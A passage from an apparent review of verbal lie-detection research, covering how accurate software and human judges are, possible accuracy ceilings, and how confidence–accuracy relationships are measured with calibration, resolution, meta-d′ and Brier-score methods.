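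- Transformer models such as BERT, an earlier kind of language model that researchers usually train further on labelled lies and truths, were 3.5 points more accurate than simple statistical models.
- Large language models were 1.2 points less accurate than simple statistical models.

In most of the studies with large language models, researchers only prompted the model for a verdict and didn't train it for the task. Loconte and colleagues also finished their searches in March 2025, so their result doesn't cover models released since then.

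The 74.4% figure may overstate how well software would do on unfamiliar material. Researchers tested only about a quarter of the models on an independent dataset, and accuracy there was 4.7 points lower than in tests within a single dataset. The accuracy of some earlier models fell to chance when the topic changed, for instance when researchers trained them on false opinions and tested them on false statements of intention.

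About a quarter of the reports used the same collection of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers on another site wrote the fake ones. A model can therefore score well by learning how the two groups' writing differs, without learning anything about deception.

The labels are also often unreliable. Only 36 of the 289 reports, about 12%, used data in which someone could verify whether each statement was true. In another 38%, experimenters told people to lie or be honest but couldn't check what they then wrote. In about 26%, researchers inferred deception from something else, such as a court's decision or a human reader's impression. Readers' impressions are particularly bad labels because readers are so often wrong.

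### Is there a ceiling?

Loconte and colleagues argue that verbal lie detection has hit a ceiling of 70% to 75% accuracy. Their main reason is that unrelated methods have similar accuracy: 70% for the two content analysis methods, 71% for interviews designed to make lying mentally harder, and 74% for software.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks. Tests on the statements that shaped the scoring may have inflated the figure for content analysis. For the interviews, Verschuere and colleagues cite a different meta-analysis that found 60%, or 55% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. In Loconte and colleagues' statistical analysis of software, predicted accuracy was only 62% for data from offline experiments, compared with about 80% for online ones. The "ceiling" could therefore be partly an average of inflated results, and the true typical figure could be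 in the 60s.

Some labeling errors can make a good method look mediocre. Suppose a method is right about 80% of statements, but 10% of the labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the method's mistakes. The method will then agree with only 74% of the labels (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A better model can't fix this, because it would be scored against the same wrong labels.

The size of these effects is hard to determine. For data with the least reliable labels, Loconte and colleagues' analysis predicts 12.8% accuracy. Bad labels can't explain a figure that low, because reversing the model's answers would make them right 87% of the time. They attribute the estimate to nearly all of this data coming from one type of source, and they advise caution about it. Their other estimates of how labels and sources affect accuracy deserve some of the same caution.

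Average accuracy also can't establish the maximum possible accuracy. To refute the ceiling, someone would need to show accuracy well above 75% on new statements, with verifiable labels, equal numbers of lies and truths, and no difference between the writers that gives away which statements are lies. The method would also have to work on a dataset from another laboratory, because the literature already contains many high scores within a single dataset, and those aren't enough.

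Researchers could also test whether the text limits accuracy by training very different models on more and more verified statements. If accuracy levelled off for all the models and they failed on the same statements, those statements probably don't contain enough information to show whether they are deceptive. If accuracy kept rising, the limit was the amount of training data. I expect both limits matter, but existing research can't separate them because so few datasets have verifiable labels. Loconte and colleagues say the accuracy ceiling is unlikely to lift under "current research conventions", and they propose building a much larger shared collection of statements.

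Any limit would also depend on what the sender had to say. A detailed answer to a well-chosen question may give away more than a two-sentence denial.

### How sure can a reader be?

Even if a method is right only 75% of the time on average, some of its verdicts can deserve more confidence than that. A few statements will be obviously suspicious or obviously fine. The signal detection model gives an idea of how many. Suppose half the statements are deceptive, impressions of lies and truths follow normal curves of equal width, and the judge knows exactly how much each impression is worth:

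| Overall accuracy | Verdicts that deserve at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 54% | practically none |
| 60% | practically none |
| 67% | 2% |
| 75% | 18% |

An unaided judge who is often 90% sure is therefore almost certainly overconfident, unless the statements are much easier to judge than usual. Even a judge who matched the best methods could justify that much confidence in fewer than one verdict in five. If only one statement in twenty is deceptive, a method with the same d′ as the one in the last row could justify 90% confidence in deception for only about one in a thousand of the deceptive statements.

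A judge needs evidence from outside the text to be that sure more often. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* describes an experiment in which every suspect had touched a briefcase, and the guilty ones had also stolen a wallet from it. When interviewers began by revealing the fingerprints on the briefcase, both guilty and innocent suspects gave plausible reasons for touching it, and judges couldn't tell them apart. When interviewers withheld the fingerprint evidence and asked whether the suspect had touched a briefcase, many guilty suspects denied having been near it. That denial might look ordinary in a transcript, but a reader who knows about the fingerprints can see that it is false.

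Even inconclusive outside evidence can make a large difference. Suppose a reader is justifiably 75% sure from the text that a sender is lying, which is odds of three to one. The reader then learns an independent fact that is three times as likely if the sender is lying as if the sender is honest. The odds become nine to one, or 90%.

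## How is the match between confidence and accuracy measured?

A judge who is right 56% of the time might still know which verdicts to trust. To find out, researchers need to keep three questions apart, because a judge can do well on one and badly on another:

- Are confident people more accurate than other people?
- Are one person's confident verdicts more accurate than that person's other verdicts?
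- When someone claims to be 75% sure, are they right 75% of the time?

The method used to compare confidence with accuracy affects the result. *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory* (Roediger, Wixted and Desoto) reviews four methods and reports that the correlation can be positive, zero or, in certain circumstances, negative.

To illustrate the measures, this section uses an imaginary judge who gives 100 verdicts on an equal mix of lies and truths, and states a 60%, 75% or 90% chance of being right each time.

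| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 16 | 53% |
| 75% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 90% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| All (average 75%) | 100 | 56 | 56% |

### Are confident people more accurate?

Researchers usually measure the match by calculating each judge's average confidence and overall accuracy, then correlating the two across judges. Our judge contributes one point, at 75% confidence and 56% accuracy. Those averages could be the same even if the judge had been least accurate on the verdicts given with 90% confidence.

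*Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* criticizes earlier lie-detection research for relying on correlations of this kind. These correlations can show whether confident judges are more accurate, but someone deciding whether to act on a verdict usually wants to know whether a confident verdict is more likely to be right.

The correlation also depends on how much people differ in accuracy. In research on eyewitnesses, *Accuracy and Confidence in Person Identification* reports a strong relationship when some witnesses had a much better chance to remember the person than others. People differ very little in their ability to detect lies, according to Bond and DePaulo's second analysis, so there is little variation in accuracy for confidence to correlate with.

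Short experiments further weaken the measured correlation between confidence and accuracy. Suppose judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of two percentage points, and each judge assesses 16 statements. Chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 12 points. Even if confidence matched true accuracy perfectly, its correlation with the measured scores would be only about 0.16.

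Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989), in *Eyewitness Accuracy and Confidence*, addressed both the question about people and the question about verdicts. They showed 96 students slides of a car hitting a pedestrian, then asked them two-option questions about what had happened and had them rate their confidence after each answer. For each of the 38 questions they analyzed, they correlated confidence with accuracy across the students, and the average correlation was 0.14. They then correlated confidence with accuracy across the questions for each student, and the average was 0.17. The two averages happened to be similar, but the correlations for individual students ranged from −0.21 to 0.60.

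### Are a judge's confident verdicts better than the rest?

Resolution, or metacognitive sensitivity, is how well a judge's confidence distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones. The simplest measure is again a correlation, this time between confidence and correctness across one judge's verdicts, with right verdicts counted as 1 and wrong ones as 0. For our judge it is 0.05.

This correlation can make useful confidence ratings look poor. Flowe, Colloff and colleagues (2017) note in *The Effects of Alcohol Intoxication on Accuracy and the Confidence–Accuracy Relationship* that the correlation can be low even when calibration is perfect, because it depends on how much the confidence ratings vary. If our judge had used the same three ratings, 60%, 75% and 90%, equally often and been right exactly that often at each one, the correlation would be only 0.28.

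#### Gamma

A popular alternative is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma coefficient. It compares every right verdict with every wrong one. A pair is concordant if the right verdict had the higher confidence, and discordant if the wrong verdict did:

gamma = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (concordant pairs + discordant pairs)

Gamma runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Pairing each of our judge's 56 right verdicts with each of the 44 wrong ones gives 2,464 pairs. The right verdict had the higher confidence in 884 pairs (concordant), the wrong verdict did in 744 (discordant), and the two were tied in 836. Gamma leaves out the ties, so it is (884 − 744) / (884 + 744), or 0.09.

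The formula leaves out ties, which can give strange results. Suppose the judge had said 60% for 99 verdicts and 90% for one, which was right. There would be 44 concordant pairs and no discordant ones, so gamma would be a perfect 1, even though the judge had singled out only one of the 56 right verdicts. More generally, Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that gamma changes with a person's tendency to give high or low ratings. Two groups can therefore have different gammas even if they recognize their mistakes equally well.

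#### The area under the type-2 ROC curve

Another measure comes from signal detection theory. The ordinary, or type-1, task is to tell lies from truths, and the type-2 task is to tell which of one's own judgments are correct.

To draw the type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, a researcher treats each confidence level as a cut-off and plots the share of right verdicts at or above it against the share of wrong verdicts at or above it. Our judge had 90% confidence in 32% of the right verdicts and 27% of the wrong ones. At a cut-off of 75%, the shares rise to 71% and 68%.

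The area under the curve is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to accuracy and 1 if every right verdict has more confidence than every wrong one. It can also be calculated from the same pairs as gamma:

area = (concordant pairs + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Our judge scores (884 + 418) / 2,464, or 0.53. The judge who singled out one right verdict would score 0.51 instead of a perfect 1. Despite such extreme cases, gamma and the ROC-based measures are much more alike than researchers had thought, as Higham and Higham (2018) prove mathematically in *New improved gamma*.

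The main weakness of the area is that it depends on how hard the task is. Someone who can't tell lies from truths at all is right only by luck, and can't know which guesses were lucky. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on data from simple visual tasks and found that both gamma and the area rose sharply when the task became easier. A low area for lie detection may therefore mean only that the verdicts are inaccurate.

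#### Meta-d′

The psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau designed meta-d′ to account for the difficulty of the task. It is the d′ that would produce the judge's pattern of confidence ratings if the judge made full use of the evidence when rating confidence. Researchers estimate it by using software to fit the signal detection model to the ratings.

Meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, so researchers often divide one by the other:

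metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings are as informative as the verdicts allow. Fleming and Lau take a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence is lost between verdict and rating. Rahnev advises more caution, because other factors, such as mixing easy and hard items, can also change the ratio.

If our judge doesn't favour either answer, d′ is 0.30 and meta-d′ is about 0.2, so the ratio is about two thirds. The difference from an ideal judge is tiny, even though the ratio is about a third lower. The table compares the two judges, assuming they have the same d′ and put the same number of verdicts at each confidence level.

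| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right, our judge | Right, ideal judge (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 16 | 15.4 |
| 75% | 40 | 22 | 22.1 |
| 90% | 30 | 18 | 18.5 |

The judge's confident verdicts are barely more accurate than the others, mostly because the judge's overall accuracy is low. Better self-knowledge could do little to change that.

The ratio is also very unstable here. It would fall to zero if the judge had been right about one more verdict at 60% confidence and one fewer at 90%, and the opposite change would raise it to about 1.3. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, which corresponds to about 69% accuracy, because a small d′ means dividing by a number close to zero. Rahnev also excluded participants who were right less than 60% of the time, since their scores can be unstable, and the average person judging lies falls below that cutoff.

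Meta-d′ is therefore least dependable at the accuracy levels typical of lie detection. *The confidence-accuracy relation* (Volz, Reinhard and Müller, 2022) compares the field's measures by reanalyzing 12 lie-detection studies. The next section covers the results.

### Do stated percentages match the share of correct verdicts?

Calibration is how closely a person's overall confidence matches their overall accuracy. Good resolution doesn't guarantee good calibration, or the reverse. Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, give the example of someone who rightly believes they answered 75% of questions correctly but is mistaken about which ones. That person has perfect calibration and poor resolution.

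#### The calibration curve

A calibration curve shows the share of correct verdicts at each level of stated confidence. Perfect calibration produces a diagonal line, with points below it showing overconfidence and points above it showing underconfidence. Our judge's curve is entirely below the diagonal and almost flat, with accuracy rising from 53% to 60% as confidence rises from 60% to 90%.

The main difficulty is that each point on the curve may rest on few verdicts. The judge got 18 of 30 verdicts right at 90% confidence, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 42% to 75%. That range shows that 90% was too high, but it is too wide to show whether accuracy rises with confidence.

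#### Overconfidence

One number can summarize the gap:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of verdicts right

For our judge it is 75% − 56%, or 19 percentage points. A negative result would mean underconfidence.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this average. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked 502 Americans to predict the results of a week of professional football games and then estimate how many they had got right. On average, participants predicted 60.6% correctly and estimated 58.7%, so as a group they were only slightly underconfident. But the typical participant's estimate was 15.7 points too high or too low. Much of that error was probably due to luck, since each person predicted only 12 to 16 games. Even people who knew their true ability exactly would have been off by about 10 points.

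Overconfidence also depends on the material. If the statements had been easier and our judge had been right 75% of the time, overconfidence would have been zero with the same confidence ratings. The base rate of deception can also change overconfidence. The imaginary judge from the first section scored 60% when half the statements were deceptive and 76% when one in ten was. If that judge's average confidence were 75% in both sets, the judge would be 15 points overconfident in the first and one point underconfident in the second.

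#### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers often use expected calibration error to test whether a model's stated probabilities are right. They divide the verdicts into bands of similar confidence, find the gap in each band, ignore its direction, and average the gaps according to how many verdicts each band contains:

expected calibration error = sum of (share of verdicts in band × |average confidence in band − share right in band|)

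For our judge, expected calibration error is 0.3 × 6.7 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 30, or 19 points. This equals the overconfidence score because the judge was overconfident in every band. If a judge were overconfident in some bands and underconfident in others, expected calibration error would be larger than the overconfidence score, because opposite errors cancel in the overconfidence score.

However, the average error depends on where the researcher draws the bands, and random variation always pushes it upwards. A perfectly calibrated judge who gave these 100 ratings would still have an average error of five or six points. A low error doesn't necessarily make the ratings useful, either. Our judge could reduce the error to zero by saying 56% every time, but nobody could use those ratings to decide which verdicts to trust.

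### One score for both

The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution. Each verdict gets a penalty equal to the square of the difference between stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is the average penalty, so lower is better:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − result)²

The Brier score is the average penalty across all verdicts, where a right verdict at 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.01 and a wrong one gets 0.81. Our judge's score is 0.290. The judge was wrong 12 times at 90% confidence, and those verdicts account for about a third of the total penalty.

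Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, because the penalty is 0.5² whether the verdict is right or wrong. The judge scored worse than this, so assuming that every verdict had a 50% chance of being right would have been more accurate than using the judge's stated confidence.

To see why, one can split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

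- Uncertainty is the share of verdicts right multiplied by the share wrong. It is highest when a judge is right half the time.
- Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share right at that confidence.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the share right at each confidence level and the judge's overall accuracy.

| Part | Calculation for our judge | Result |
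|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.56 × 0.44 | 0.2464 |
| Calibration error | 0.3 × 0.067² + 0.4 × 0.20² + 0.3 × 0.30² | 0.0443 |
| Resolution | 0.3 × 0.027² + 0.4 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.04² | 0.0007 |
| Brier score | 0.2464 + 0.0443 − 0.0007 | 0.290 |

Our judge's resolution of 0.0007 is no evidence that confidence tracks accuracy. With three confidence levels and 100 verdicts, a judge whose confidence was unrelated to accuracy would have an average resolution of about 0.005, because the share of correct verdicts would differ between levels by chance.

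#### What relabelling can and can't repair

Suppose a supervisor replaces each of the judge's confidence levels with the share of verdicts at that level that were correct, so 60% becomes 53%, 75% becomes 55% and 90% becomes 60%. Calibration error on these verdicts drops to zero, and the Brier score improves from 0.290 to 0.2457, slightly better than answering 50% every time.

Relabelling the confidence percentages leaves resolution at 0.0007. Gamma and the area under the type-2 ROC curve also stay the same, because the verdicts are still in the same order of confidence. The supervisor now knows that none of the verdicts deserves much trust, but is no better at identifying the correct ones. Assigning 56% to every verdict would give a Brier score of 0.2464, almost as good as the score with the relabelled percentages. The relabelled percentages would probably do a little worse on new verdicts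 than on the ones used to choose them.

Relabelling can help someone with good resolution far more. Fleming and Lau describe an imaginary person who is right 60% of the time, and who gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her Brier score is 0.262, which is also worse than answering 50% every time. But her ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so anyone who knew her pattern could trust her answers at 90% and reject those at 80%.

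The Brier scores of 0.262 and 0.290 barely reflect this difference, so researchers who report the Brier score should also report its parts. Comparing scores from different experiments is also risky, because the uncertainty term depends on how often judges were right.

### How to ask for confidence

The way an experimenter collects confidence ratings determines which of these measures they can use.

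#### Percentages or a rating scale

When there are two possible verdicts, a confidence scale only needs to run from 50% to 100%. A judge who is guessing has a 50% chance of being right, and one who thinks the chance is lower should switch to the other answer. Cash and colleagues used this scale for the football predictions, labelling 50% "Toss-Up" and 100% "Guaranteed".

Many experimenters instead ask judges to rate their confidence on a scale such as 1 to 7. Judges may find this easier, and it is good enough for gamma, the type-2 ROC curve and meta-d′, which use only the order of the ratings. But a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right, so these ratings can't be used to measure overconfidence or underconfidence.

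Converting ratings to percentages afterwards doesn't solve the problem. The students in Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth's experiment gave an average confidence of 5.33 on a scale where 1 meant a pure guess and 10 meant absolutely sure, and 63% of their answers were right. There are at least two ways to convert that average:

- Dividing by 10 gives 53%, so the students look 10 points underconfident.
- Counting a pure guess as 50% and absolute certainty as 100% gives 74%, so they look 11 points overconfident.

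In *Metacognitive monitoring and calibration in the vocal emotion recognition task*, Sinvani and Fogel-Grinvald (2026) asked listeners to choose which of six emotions a speaker was expressing and to rate their confidence from 0 to 6. They converted the ratings to probabilities by dividing them by six, then compared them with accuracy. A rating of 0, labelled "not at all confident", became a 0% chance of being right, although a random guess among six emotions would be right about 17% of the time.

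#### After each verdict or once at the end

If our judge gave only one estimate at the end, such as "I got about 75 right", an experimenter could still calculate overconfidence but couldn't plot a calibration curve or measure resolution.

Single ratings can also be ambiguous. Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that the people who did worst on a test overestimated themselves the most, and concluded that incompetence also keeps people from recognizing it. But Fleming and Lau point out that you can't tell from a single rating whether someone fails to notice their mistakes or is reluctant to give themselves a low score.

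Experimenters can lose the same information by averaging. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview*, judges rated their confidence in each verdict from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged each judge's ratings separately for liars and truth tellers. Those averages can show whether judges felt surer about one group, but researchers need the individual ratings to tell whether a judge's surest verdicts were the most accurate.

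#### Separate curves for "deceptive" and "honest" verdicts

A single calibration curve can hide large errors when lies are rare. Take the first section's judge again, who is right about 80% of truths and 40% of lies, with 10 deceptive statements in 100. Suppose the judge is 75% confident every time. Overall accuracy is 76%, so calibration looks nearly perfect. Split by verdict, it looks very different:

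| Verdict | Number | Right | Share right | Stated confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deceptive" | 22 | 4 | 18% | +57 points |
| "Honest" | 78 | 72 | 92% | −17 points |
| All | 100 | 76 | 76% | −1 point |

Someone who took this judge's accusations at face value would expect about three in four to be right, but fewer than one in five would be.

Pooling "honest" and "deceptive" verdicts can also create the appearance of resolution. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, found that confidence went along with a tendency to see messages as truthful, whether or not they were. When lies are rare, most "honest" verdicts are right, so a judge who is always more confident in them will seem to know which verdicts to trust. That judge may still be unable to tell which "honest" verdicts are mistaken, and separate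 curves for the two kinds of verdict would show this.

A similar split appears in research on police line-ups. Flowe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which confidence predicted accuracy better for witnesses who picked someone out than for those who picked nobody.

The split should follow the judge's verdict, not the ground truth, because someone deciding how much to trust a verdict of "deceptive" knows the verdict but not whether the sender lied. Splitting leaves less data for each curve. If our first judge's 100 verdicts were evenly divided between "deceptive" and "honest", each curve would have only 15 to 20 verdicts at each confidence level.

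## Does confidence tell right verdicts from wrong ones?

A judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether a verdict is right. Most lie-detection studies have found no relationship between confidence and accuracy, or a very weak one. Some researchers argue that these studies tested for it in the wrong way, and that judges' surest verdicts are more accurate than the rest. Either way, people are right only about 54% of the time, so even a judge who knew exactly how reliable each verdict was could be very confident in only a few.

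### Are confident judges more accurate?

DePaulo and colleagues combined 18 independent samples of judges and found an average correlation of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy, which was not significantly different from zero. Correlations of this kind usually compare people, so the result suggests that choosing the most confident judges is a poor way to find the most accurate ones. It doesn't show whether an individual judge is more accurate when more confident.

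The correlation of 0.04 is hard to interpret even as a measure of whether more confident people are more accurate. Judges differ so little in ability that, in the previous section's example of a short experiment, the correlation would be only about 0.16 even if every judge's confidence matched their true ability perfectly.

DePaulo and colleagues found that judges were more confident when they saw a message as truthful. That could partly explain why their judges were also more confident when rating actual truths than actual lies. At the pooled rates that Bond and DePaulo reported, judges call truths honest more often than they call lies honest. If they feel surer whenever they say "honest", truths will get higher average confidence, even if the judges can't tell which of their verdicts are wrong.

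That extra confidence isn't justified when lies and truths are equally common. At the same pooled rates, about 54% of "honest" verdicts and 55% of "deceptive" ones would be right.

*Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* (Curci and colleagues, 2019) shows that confidence and accuracy can be related in a more complicated way than a near-zero overall correlation suggests. Twenty Italian volunteers each talked on camera for about three minutes about a holiday, which ten of them had invented. Fifty judges each watched ten interviews, decided whether each speaker was lying, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They were right 53% of the time (60% for truths and 46% for lies), and their average confidence was 6.95.

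More confident judges were more accurate on truths (correlation 0.30) but less accurate on lies (−0.32). Curci and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to call a stranger a liar, and so feel unsure even when they correctly do so. But judges' average confidence was almost the same for liars (6.93) and truth tellers (6.90), which doesn't fit that explanation well.

The confident judges may have been more trusting, which would raise their score on truths and lower it on lies. But if judges differed a lot in how trusting they were, the two scores should have been negatively correlated, and the correlation was 0.00. With 50 judges, though, a weak negative correlation could easily have gone unnoticed. The two correlations with confidence are also imprecise, and the true value of either could be close to zero.

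Smaller experiments can be even less informative. *Sitting in Judgment* tested whether judges' posture affects their accuracy. In one of its experiments, with 32 judges, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was −0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.47 to 0.22), so confident judges could have been clearly less accurate than others, equally accurate, or somewhat more accurate.

The best large-scale evidence that more confident judges are more accurate comes from studies of adults judging children. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* summarizes a 2017 meta-analysis by Jennifer Gongola, Nicholas Scurich and Jodi Quas, which pooled 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged statements by 1,858 children aged 3 to 15. The adults were right 54% of the time, much like people judging adults, and recognized 63.8% of truths and 47.5%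 of lies. More confident adults were more accurate, but Gongola and colleagues call the relationship "meager at best" and advise adults not to treat confidence as a strong sign that they are right.

One possible reason for the difference is that people vary more in how well they judge children than in how well they judge adults. In the experiment on students' consistency described earlier, students' performance was highly reliable across two sessions when they judged children answering yes-or-no questions, but not when they judged adults telling stories. Many of the experiments in Gongola and colleagues' meta-analysis also used yes-or-no questions. If some adults are consistently better than others at this task, their confidence could reflect that difference.

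### What signal detection theory predicts

In *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions*, Smith and Leach (2019) use signal detection theory to argue that if judges can tell lies from truths at all, their confident verdicts should be right more often than their hesitant ones. An impression far from the judge's threshold for calling a statement a lie is stronger evidence for the verdict, and it should also make the judge more confident.

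Smith and Leach tested this with confidence–accuracy characteristic analysis, which plots the share of correct decisions at each level of confidence. They report that high-confidence decisions were more accurate than low-confidence ones. They argue that earlier studies failed to find this partly because they correlated each judge's average confidence with the share of lies that judge caught. That correlation could also mislead if confident judges tend to be more trusting. Trusting judges catch fewer lies, so the correlation could be negative even if every judge was most accurate when most confident.

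One can work out how large the effect should be. Suppose half the statements are lies, the impressions of lies and truths follow normal curves of equal width, and the judge favors neither answer. Lies are then centered d′/2 above the midpoint on the scale of suspicion, and truths d′/2 below it. At a distance of x standard deviations above the midpoint, the curve for lies is exp(d′ × x) times as high as the curve for truths. That gives the odds that the statement is a lie. By symmetry, the same odds apply to "honest" verdicts below the midpoint, so for either verdict:

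chance of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−d′ × x))

With the pooled d′ of 0.24, a verdict based on an impression two standard deviations from the midpoint has odds of exp(0.48), or about 1.6 to 1, of being right, which is a 62% chance. With a d′ of 1, the chance would be 88%.

The table shows what an ideal judge, whose confidence always follows the strength of the impression, could achieve at three levels of skill.

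| | d′ = 0.24 | d′ = 0.5 | d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts right | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| Right at 0.5 standard deviations | 53% | 56% | 62% |
| Right at 1 standard deviation | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| Right at 2 standard deviations | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| Less confident half of verdicts right | 52% | 54% | 59% |
| More confident half of verdicts right | 58% | 66% | 79% |

At a d′ of 1, someone could use confidence to separate fairly good verdicts from poor ones. At the usual d′ for lie detection, the more confident half of verdicts is less than six percentage points more accurate than the other half. Only about one verdict in twenty comes from an impression more than two standard deviations from the midpoint, and even those verdicts would be right just 64% of the time.

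Confidence helps even less when deception is rare. If one statement in twenty is deceptive, an impression two standard deviations towards "deceptive" raises the chance of deception from 5% to only about 8%, so an ideal judge wouldn't accuse the sender with any confidence.

Smith and Leach can therefore be right that confidence carries information, even if it carries too little to be much use. Low accuracy also makes resolution harder to measure (see the previous section). Vuorre (2021) identifies a related limitation in studies of learning where people can get answers right by guessing.

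The prediction also depends on verdicts and confidence coming from the same impression. A judge might base a verdict on a story's content but feel confident because the story was easy to follow. Confidence could then be unrelated to accuracy even if the judge could tell lies from truths quite well.

### Are the studies too small to find the effect?

In Bond and DePaulo's typical sample, 41 judges made 16 verdicts each, or 656 in all. Suppose the judges were ideal, with a d′ of 0.24, and a researcher compared the accuracy of the more confident half of the verdicts with that of the less confident half. The expected gap is 5.6 percentage points, but chance would make the measured gap vary by about four points either way. The researcher would find a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. Finding one 80% of the time would take about 2,400 verdicts. It would take more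 if judges' confidence followed their impressions imperfectly, or if verdicts about the same sender tended to be right or wrong together.

A typical experiment that finds no relationship between confidence and accuracy is therefore weak evidence against Smith and Leach's argument. The reanalysis by Volz and colleagues is stronger evidence. They applied the measures that lie-detection researchers have used to 12 studies with 2,817 participants in total, and none of the studies showed a relationship on any measure.

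These studies averaged about 235 participants. If each participant had given 16 verdicts, a study of that size would have had a better than 90% chance of detecting the accuracy gap between the more and less confident halves of an ideal judge's verdicts. With only four verdicts each, the chance would have been about 40%, and the chance that twelve such studies would all miss the gap is below 1%. This calculation assumes that the studies were equally large and that their judges had the pooled d′. Some of the measures may also be less sensitive than comparing the two halves. Still, small samples alone probably don't explain why all twelve studies missed the gap. More likely, real judges' confidence carries even less information than their low accuracy would allow, or the judges in these studies were worse than average at telling lies from truths.

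The disagreement is real, but it is narrower than whether confidence tracks accuracy at all. Both sides could be describing their own data correctly if the judges in Smith and Leach's data were better at telling lies from truths. This could be tested, because the signal detection account predicts that accuracy should rise most steeply with confidence in the studies with the highest d′. If judges with a d′ of 1 were no more accurate when they were sure, that would be evidence against Smith and Leach's account, but the same result at a d′ of 0.1 would be almost no evidence either way.

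Volz and colleagues call for more research on how people decide how confident to be when judging whether someone is lying. The theory covers how useful that confidence could be, but not what people base it on.

### Tasks where confidence is a better guide

People have some ability to tell when they are right. Eyewitness researchers have found that confidence can be quite informative about accuracy when a witness picks someone from a fair line-up for the first time and immediately says how sure they are. Confidence stated later is less trustworthy, because the witness may by then have heard that they chose the police's suspect or seen the face again.

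An eyewitness with a strong memory of a face is more likely to be right, and a strong memory also feels different from a weak one. A person judging a stranger's statement usually has no memory of the events and can only judge whether the statement seems honest.

Readers can often tell whether they remember a text correctly, even if they can't tell whether its author was honest. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) describe experiments in which people heard or read a short text, recalled its details, and rated their confidence. They were significantly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so reading in itself doesn't prevent confidence from tracking accuracy.

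#### Synthetic photographs

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested whether ordinary people can spot AI-generated images that might be used as evidence in a consumer or insurance dispute, such as pictures of damaged cars or spoiled food. Each of 136 participants saw ten real and ten synthetic images, answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure", and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Excluding the 5% of responses that were "unsure", 64.8% of answers were correct, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.76, roughly three times the average for lie detection.

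Accuracy rose from about 30% at a confidence rating of 2 to 82% at the highest rating, so confidence was a useful guide to which verdicts to trust. But participants were far too confident. The researchers converted the ratings to percentages by treating 1 as a 50% chance of being right and 7 as certainty. Average confidence on that scale was about 85%, some 20 points above accuracy, and participants were wrong 18% of the time when they said they were certain. Tan and colleagues describe participants' confidence as well calibrated, but it would be more accurate to say that it had good resolution, meaning that it distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones, at least on this set of images.

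The choice of images may have made confidence look more useful than it would be elsewhere. Participants spotted 93% of the images from one generator, Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 48.5% of those from another, Gemini-3-Pro-Image. If people are sure and right about obvious fakes but have to guess about good ones, confidence will track accuracy across the whole set, though it might not help at all among images from the best generator alone.

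If a collection of transcripts mixed clumsy lies with polished ones, confident verdicts might be more accurate overall, but that would be little evidence that confidence tracks accuracy on the polished lies.

#### News items

Guigon, Villeval and Dreher (2024), in *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, studied people's confidence in their judgments of news items that gave them very little evidence. Each of 258 students in France read 48 short items about ecology, democracy or social justice, such as a claim that France's greenhouse gas emissions had fallen by 4% in 2018 for the first time. The students used a slider to say whether each item was true or false and how likely they were to be right, and the payment scheme rewarded honest estimates.

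The students were right 51.6% of the time. Their confidence explained only 0.12% of the variation in whether they were right, a correlation of about 0.03. Guigon and colleagues conclude that the relationship is negligible and that the students' confidence was uncalibrated.

That is a fair conclusion for practical purposes, but the result doesn't show that the students had poor insight into their own judgments. An ideal judge who was right 51.6% of the time would have a correlation of only about 0.02 between confidence and accuracy. The researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous items to keep accuracy close to chance, which meant confidence could barely correlate with it. They did find a slight positive relationship across more than 12,000 verdicts, with a 95% interval that excluded zero, but an experiment of ordinary size would almost certainly have missed it.

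The response scale also makes the calibration results hard to interpret. The slider let students state any confidence from 1% to 100%, although anyone less than 50% confident in an answer should have switched to the other one. The study reports underconfidence at ratings below 50% and overconfidence above 50%. Some of the apparent underconfidence may come from students who used a low number to mean "I'm guessing".

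This experiment also wasn't about lying, since the false items came from sources that hadn't intended to deceive anyone. The students were judging whether claims were correct. The experiment is useful here mainly because they had only short texts to judge and the researchers measured what made them confident.

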